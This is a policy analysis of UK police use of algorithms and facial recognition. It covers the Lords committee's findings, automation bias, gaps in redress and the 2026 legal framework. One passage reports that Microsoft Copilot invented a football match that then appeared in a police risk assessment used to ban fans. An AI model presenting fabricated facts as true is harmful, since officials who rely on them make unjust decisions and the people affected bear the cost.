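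Software can also alter evidence without leaving an obvious trace. The forensic analyst David Spreadborough told the committee that error correction in a CCTV system could artificially construct parts of a person or vehicle. A jury would see what looked like an ordinary recording. The committee wanted precise documentation and expert evaluation wherever an algorithm might have changed evidence this way. It also heard concern that judges would become "the long arm of the algorithm", feeling bound to accept computer suggestions.

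Lord Hope, a retired senior judge, told peers about an appeal he had presided over, brought by a man convicted on the basis of a primitive form of facial recognition. The man insisted the identification was mistaken, but because of problems with legal aid he had no expert to challenge it. The court set the conviction aside. At the retrial he had expert help, and the jury convicted him again.

The second verdict does not make the first trial fair. Hope's case suggests that a defendant can challenge even unfamiliar technology if somebody pays for an expert and the expert can examine it. A supplier's secrecy could prevent that examination. The committee therefore wanted producers to design their tools to be explainable, and Hope considered explainability crucial to cross-examination.

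Baroness Hamwee compared the risk to the Post Office scandal. Hundreds of branch managers were convicted after Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, reported shortfalls often caused by its own faults. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence otherwise. The managers had difficulty finding such evidence because the Post Office and its supplier held the technical records.

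Parliament quashed many of the convictions by statute in 2024, but the presumption remained in force. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it. Changing it would help with faulty software but would not solve the problem with facial recognition. A face-matching program can work as its developers intended and still pick the wrong person, because it only estimates how similar two images are. A court needs to know whether the program was working on the day, and also how often it picks the wrong person with images of similar quality and people from the same demographic group.

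### Would an officer catch the mistake?

The committee found a "significant and worrying body of evidence" that users were failing to engage meaningfully with the tools' output, according to Legal Futures' *Peers call for national body to regulate use of AI*. One cause is what psychologists call automation bias. Zerilli et al., in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, define it as deferring to a system so much that users overlook or ignore evidence that it is failing.

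Training offered little protection. The Law Gazette reported that police did not have to learn how to use the tools, what law applied to them or how they might be biased. David Tucker of the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, told the committee that there was "very little mandatory training in policing" of any kind. Computer Weekly's *Police tech introduced with little scrutiny or training* reported that the college trained officers on national databases but not on most tools that forces bought locally. Suppliers provided some training. That may teach officers how to operate a tool, but a company has less reason to explain when to distrust its product. Baroness Sanderson, passing on someone else's comparison, said police technology had no equivalent of a car's MOT, the annual roadworthiness test, or a driver's licence.

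Ministers answered that a person would always decide. Sharpe also pointed to new College of Policing guidance on live facial recognition, which required chief officers to ensure training on how to respond to an alert and on the technology's effects. This was a real improvement for one tool, but it did not address the general problem. The government said in its written response that it could not make the police undertake the training the committee wanted.

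Hamwee thought that "clicking a button on a screen is not enough" if the user starts by assuming that the computer is right. Usually, the tool produces a result and a person approves it. She preferred a witness's idea of putting the machine in the loop of human decision-making, where the person is already working on the decision and uses the tool as one source of information. An officer might, for example, compare two faces and write down a view before seeing the software's score.

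The most detailed British evidence on how officers handle alerts comes from Fussey and Murray (2019), University of Essex academics who observed six of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials. They analysed 42 matches. Officers judged 16 not credible and took no action. Officers tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, the system had misidentified 14 and correctly identified eight.

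The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports from this study that 81% of the people flagged were wrongly matched. This slightly overstates what the researchers could confirm, since nobody checked the four people who got away. The Metropolitan Police complained about the study's "negative and unbalanced tone". The study's figures fully support neither side. Officers rejected more than a third of the computer's matches, so they did not simply obey it, but they also accepted 14 wrong matches that were discovered only after police had stopped somebody.

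Other research on whether people defer to algorithms is also mixed. In a 2020 experiment by John Howard and colleagues, people judging whether two faces matched shifted towards the answer an algorithm had supposedly given. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported in 2023 that participants in their three Dutch experiments followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype, but the third, with civil servants, did not reproduce this. For *The ‘uberization of policing’*, Sandhu and Fussey interviewed people in British police organisations that were trying out forecasting software. Many officers knew that the data contained errors and biases, and some were reluctant to use the forecasts at all.

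Deference is therefore not inevitable, and it probably depends on the task. An officer who knows a neighbourhood has grounds to doubt a crime map, but a face match is harder to doubt. Lord Hogan-Howe, a former Metropolitan Police commissioner, argued that facial recognition is far better at spotting people than people are, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). If he is right, that is a good reason to use the software, but also a reason not to rely on officers to correct its matches by eye. An identity document or an alibi would be a better check, because neither depends on the resemblance that produced the match.

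A more recent error came from West Midlands Police, which several peers had praised for its ethics committee. In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group barred Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters from a football match at Aston Villa, after receiving the force's risk assessment. The police intelligence mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he admitted that it came from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, and apologised. He retired that month after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him.

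People could have checked the claim at every stage just by looking at West Ham's fixtures. The police inspectorate found that the force had shown confirmation bias by looking for evidence to support the ban it already favoured. This complicates the remedy Hamwee preferred, because humans were leading the process and the machine was only helping, but they had little reason to question a detail that suited them. A rule that officers must reach their own view first would reduce deference to the computer, but it could also make them less critical of any output that supports that view.

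### What the law now requires of the human

When the committee reported, data protection law generally protected people from significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed this restriction. While the legislation was before Parliament, Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* explained that organisations could make such decisions more freely under it. In return, the people affected could make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the result. Ministers also gained the power to specify what counts as meaningful human involvement.

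The Act made a parallel change to the rules for law enforcement. It kept tighter limits on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, so it did not give police general permission to act on a face match without human involvement. But police can withhold the safeguards when necessary to avoid, for example, obstructing an investigation, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

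The barrister Louise Hooper told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025) that campaign groups thought the Act had "watered down" existing protections. The change at least emphasises whether human involvement is meaningful, which is close to the Lords committee's own concern. It also makes the human check more important where the evidence that it works is weakest. Someone who does not know that a computer made the decision cannot ask for a person to review it, and when the police withhold that information, the quality of the later review depends on the force itself.

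## Who was responsible for oversight, and was existing law enough?

No single organisation was in charge of how the police used algorithmic tools. The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee asked two national policing bodies for a family tree of the organisations involved, and heard that it would probably be "more of a bush than a tree". Kit Malthouse, the policing minister, accepted that description when he appeared before the committee in January 2022. He said technology had moved so fast that successive governments had kept adding to the structure they inherited, without going back to ask what they would have built from scratch.

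### Thirty bodies and programmes

The committee's report lists 30 bodies and programmes with some role in governing these tools, but many of them do not supervise anyone, so the total is a poor measure of how closely the police were being watched. The list, which the technology news site The Stack reprints, includes regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office, but also a fund for police research, a programme to tackle organised exploitation and the Royal Statistical Society. One entry, the National Police Chiefs' Council, had eleven committees dealing with different aspects of new technology.

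The committee was more concerned about duplication, and thought recent attempts to simplify oversight had made the field more crowded. Witnesses disagreed about which guidance and laws applied. The Bar Council, which represents barristers, said it was not clear that AI had any effective legal framework. Members concluded that users were "in effect making it up as they go along", which Baroness Ludford quoted in the Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

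The committee recommended a single national body, independent of government, with its own budget and a basis in statute. The body would have had the power to impose a moratorium on a technology. The committee also wanted all the relevant law and guidance collected in one place, and a taskforce to work out who should be responsible when a tool failed.

### Where would someone complain about a wrong risk score?

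Suppose a police tool rates a man as likely to commit violence, partly because somebody has attached another man's conviction to his record. Officers start visiting his home, and he may never find out why. When Baroness Hamwee asked Malthouse whether people in this position could learn how the police had reached their view, he answered, "Yes, if they need to know", and said that police sometimes had good reason not to alert a suspect.

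If the man does find out, he might reasonably have four concerns, each for a different body. Lord Sharpe, the Home Office minister, told peers in November 2022 that people could take data protection concerns to the Information Commissioner, and concerns about fairness or equality to the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The police complaints authority could look at how individual officers had behaved, and the police inspectorate could look at whether the police were justified in using the tool.

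The Information Commissioner could probably help him most. The man can ask the force to correct inaccurate data, and the commissioner can order it to do so, though only a court can award him compensation. This works well for the incorrect conviction in his record. But if every fact in the record were right and the tool exaggerated the danger he posed, the force could reply that the score was an estimate and that it had recorded it accurately.

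The Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate a force or support a court case, but it does not rule on individual complaints. To show discrimination, the man would also need to know how the tool had scored other people, which only the force or its supplier would know. A complaint about officers would normally go to the force first, with the national complaints body investigating the most serious cases. The investigation might well find that the officers had followed force policy and done nothing wrong. The inspectorate assesses forces' performance and can recommend changes, but it does not settle personal grievances.

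He could also write to his elected police and crime commissioner, who could question the chief constable but not overrule an operational decision. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner would have no reason to get involved, since the score didn't use cameras or biometric data. Sharpe said that contracts should deal with poor performance, but the man is not a party to the force's contract with its supplier.

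The man's remaining option is the courts. A judge could declare the police's actions unlawful, but he would usually have to start a judicial review within three months and might have to pay the force's costs if he lost. He has a fair chance of getting the wrong conviction removed, but is much less likely to find anyone who will decide whether the tool is accurate enough to use on people. The committee concluded that there was no clear line of accountability when these tools failed or officers misused them, and no satisfactory way for people to seek redress.

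### Was existing law enough?

Ministers published their reply, the *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* (2022), on 23 June. They said there was already "a comprehensive network of checks and balances", according to Computer Weekly. They agreed that the subject was increasingly important but urged a long-term view, pointing out that fingerprints and DNA had once been controversial too.

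Malthouse had already told the committee that if Lancashire Police wanted software to predict who was likely to commit murder, it would have to comply with data protection, human rights and equality law, as well as the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. It would also answer to its elected commissioner. He thought principles were better than detailed rules because no statute could anticipate every circumstance, and he said the law on police use of force works the same way.

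Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member and former director of Liberty, used the 1984 Act to argue the opposite. Parliament passed it after the Brixton riots and Lord Scarman's report on them, and it brought police powers together in one place. She complained that police witnesses had repeated "proportionality" like a mantra, and said nobody would accept proportionality as a sufficient rule for powers of arrest.

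Malthouse and the committee disagreed less than it seemed, because the committee also wanted a statute of general principles, with the minimum standards left to regulations that ministers could update more easily. Malthouse was right that general laws already covered the police, as Ed Bridges showed when he won his facial recognition case. But the committee saw a gap, because those laws did not set out what a force should check before it started using a tool.

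### Leaving it to the courts

Malthouse wanted people to challenge police algorithms in court rather than have Parliament pass new laws on them, according to Computer Weekly's *Test police algorithms in court rather than legislate, Lords told* (2022). He compared this to the early days of speed cameras, when expert witnesses disputed whether a camera was correctly calibrated and the white lines on the road were correctly placed.

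Hamwee replied that "nothing goes to court unless someone takes it there", which requires determination, emotional energy and money. Even a successful case produces a judgment about one set of facts, not a systematic evaluation of the technology. Lord Paddick, a former senior police officer, added that judges do not like having to fill gaps in legislation.

The speed camera comparison also leaves out how a case begins. An accused driver knows that a camera was involved because the prosecution relies on it, but the man with the wrong risk score may have nothing to contest. Sharpe told the Lords that challenging technology in court was resource-intensive and best reserved for exceptional circumstances. The advice was sensible, but it undermined his colleague's argument that the courts could take the place of legislation.

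### Independence and innovation

The government also cited the independence of chief constables. It saw no need for more central guidance on accountability because elected commissioners already held forces to account. Malthouse pointed out that even he could not dismiss a chief constable.

Hamwee thought this was "overdefensive" when all 43 forces apply the same law. Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative member of the committee, doubted that elected commissioners could provide meaningful scrutiny. He said they lacked the expertise, and that low turnout at some of their elections left them without much authority. The government later decided to abolish the commissioners, which removes the main local check ministers had relied on.

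Ministers also feared that new rules would discourage forces from experimenting. Malthouse thought chief constables should be free to try new equipment. Sharpe warned that acting before anyone fully understood the technology was also risky. In its written response, the government objected that moratoria would cause significant delays.

Hamwee answered that standards support innovation because people are more likely to trust something that meets them. The Metropolitan Police, one of the leading users of facial recognition, also wanted clearer rules and asked the committee for a code of practice organised by type of technology, such as AI, data analytics and biometrics. Malthouse told members that the government had itself proposed a code for police use of new technologies, so he was not against written rules as such. The delays were a fair objection to holding up every new product for approval,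 but a weaker one to letting somebody stop a tool that was already going wrong.

### Could an ethics committee overrule elected officials?

A few police forces had ethics committees to advise them on new technology, the best known being at West Midlands Police. The Lords committee wanted statutory ethics committees at local or regional level. In its written response, the government said such groups could give useful advice, but that only MPs and elected police and crime commissioners were "empowered to act on behalf of the public". Sharpe warned that a statutory panel might override those elected officials.

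Malthouse asked the peers questioning him, "Are we not the national ethics committee?" Hamwee later said she doubted that Parliament was qualified for the job, and that overriding democracy was "not how any of the ethics organisations approach it".

The government's objection was reasonable for a committee that could veto a deployment, but it did not explain why the same objection applied to one that a force only had to consult and answer in public. Unelected bodies already had power over the police. For example, the Information Commissioner can order a force to stop breaking data protection law. Another committee member, Baroness Primarolo, suggested the fertility regulator as a model, because it weighs what is medically possible against what is ethically acceptable.

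### The diagnosis but not the cure

In her *Letter dated 6 July 2022* to Priti Patel, then Home Secretary, Hamwee wrote that the committee was "disheartened" by the response, which seemed to members "more satisfied with the current position" than their evidence justified. She later told the Lords that "disheartened" was the strongest word she felt she could courteously use.

Sharpe was more conciliatory in the November debate. He said there was "significant agreement" about the challenges and recognised the risk of overlap between oversight bodies, but he was still not persuaded by the recommendations. Hamwee concluded that the government agreed with "our diagnosis, but not what we propose as the cure". She thought his list of places to complain confirmed the committee's point about institutional confusion.

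Her summary slightly overstated how much Sharpe agreed with her. Both thought the technologies raised difficult questions, but he had also called the existing regulatory model "proportionate and mature", which the committee plainly did not believe.

### The watchdog ministers tried to abolish

The government had its own plan to simplify oversight. It had already combined the separate biometrics and surveillance camera commissioners into one post, and in July 2022 it introduced a data protection bill that would have abolished that post. Lord Clement-Jones described the proposed abolition as "shooting the messenger". Biometric Update's *UK Government rejects Lords’ police inquiry’s biometrics, tech recommendations* reports that only a month before introducing the bill, the government had named the commissioner among the bodies it would rely on to monitor new technologies.

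The bill had not passed when Parliament broke up for the 2024 general election, and the data legislation that followed in 2025 kept the post. But the biometrics role was empty for just under a year before William Webster, a professor at the University of Stirling, took over both roles in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*.

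In 2023 the National Police Chiefs' Council adopted a Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing, which committed forces to AI that was lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. The covenant gave 43 forces a common vocabulary, and it supports the ministers' view that the police would develop standards without a new statute. But it is voluntary, and someone given a wrong risk score could not sue a force for breaking it, although they could quote it in a complaint.

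Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, and the Home Office changed its position. When it opened a consultation on facial recognition law in December 2025, it named five bodies that shared oversight and argued that the arrangement was inefficient. The five were the four that Sharpe had recommended to complainants in 2022, plus the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

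In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, reached a similar conclusion about AI in general. It called the legal landscape "patchy and confused" and found that no single body co-ordinated regulation, so some people harmed by AI would be unable to get redress. It also criticised technology companies for passing liability on to the organisations that use their systems, because those organisations are often less able to identify the risks. The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

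The two inquiries were not entirely independent, because Karen Yeung, a witness in the Lords inquiry, was special adviser to the human rights committee. But the later inquiry held ten evidence sessions of its own and looked well beyond the police, so it still provides substantial support for what the Lords had found four years earlier.

### The new framework

On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. It said in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that existing legal requirements lay "across a vast patchwork system" that needed a clear and consistent set of laws, although ministers had called much the same system comprehensive in 2022.

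The law would allow the police to use facial recognition only when its use was proportionate and based on intelligence. A new independent watchdog would take over and expand existing oversight roles, advise on standards and check compliance. The government would consult it on a statutory code of practice for the police. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. This is weaker than the power to impose a moratorium that the committee proposed, because a judge would have the final say. But members of the public would not have to bring the case themselves, because the watchdog would do it.

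The announcement says police would use facial recognition only when they believed that wanted people might be in an area. It also praises the technology's use at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Checking on registered offenders may be worthwhile, but most of the 86 were apparently not wanted for anything, so the example fits the stated rule poorly. The code will have to settle whether such people belong on a watchlist.

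### Does it cover risk scores?

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) describes a framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" and also refers to "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". Neither description obviously covers a map of likely burglaries or a program that scores people from their police records.

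Some of the announcement's language is broader, with promises of independent testing for bias in "any technologies used by law enforcement" and a watchdog for "current and future technologies". Read literally, these phrases would cover risk scores. According to Neighbourhood Watch's *Government launches consultation facial recognition technology*, the consultation had asked whether to cover inferential tools, which draw conclusions about people, and object recognition. JUSTICE (2026) urged the government to include any tool that police use to profile people or infer information about them.

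Parliament would be able to add technologies later, so the framework could cover predictive policing even if it does not at first. But the government's description does not clearly include the tool that scored the man in the example, and the announcement does not give the watchdog a role in deciding individual complaints. On those terms, he would still have to choose among the same bodies as in 2022.

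The measures are due to be part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet introduced when Webster commented on the plan on 17 November. The bill would apply to police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use biometric systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

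### What police and civil liberties groups think

The police figures quoted in the government's announcement were supportive. Al Murray, the director of PoliceAI, said a clearer framework would help forces adopt the technology consistently and with public confidence. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, said live facial recognition had "had a difficult start" but would catch many more criminals if there were proper safeguards and an officer made the final decision. The Home Office chose these quotations, so they don't show what police in general think, but they suggest that at least some senior figures see legislation as a way to expand the technology's use.

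In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan, particularly the promise of compliance powers and a single oversight body. He had watched recent deployments and seen practice vary between forces, and he thought national standards could help correct this. He also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether each technology was effective and acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. The Lords committee had asked similar questions in 2022.

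In the *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the Commissioner supported responsible use of facial recognition but insisted that data protection law "must remain central". This also matters for risk scores, which data protection law covers but the new framework may not.

Campaigners had wanted legislation for years but were wary of what it might permit. In its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complained that facial recognition had spread across police forces and businesses without a specific law governing it. The spread continued after the government's announcement. On 20 November, Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised a trial in which 100 Metropolitan Police officers were using handheld devices to scan people's faces on the street.

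Five days later, the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into AI in policing generally, so its members can ask ministers whether the new watchdog will oversee risk scores.
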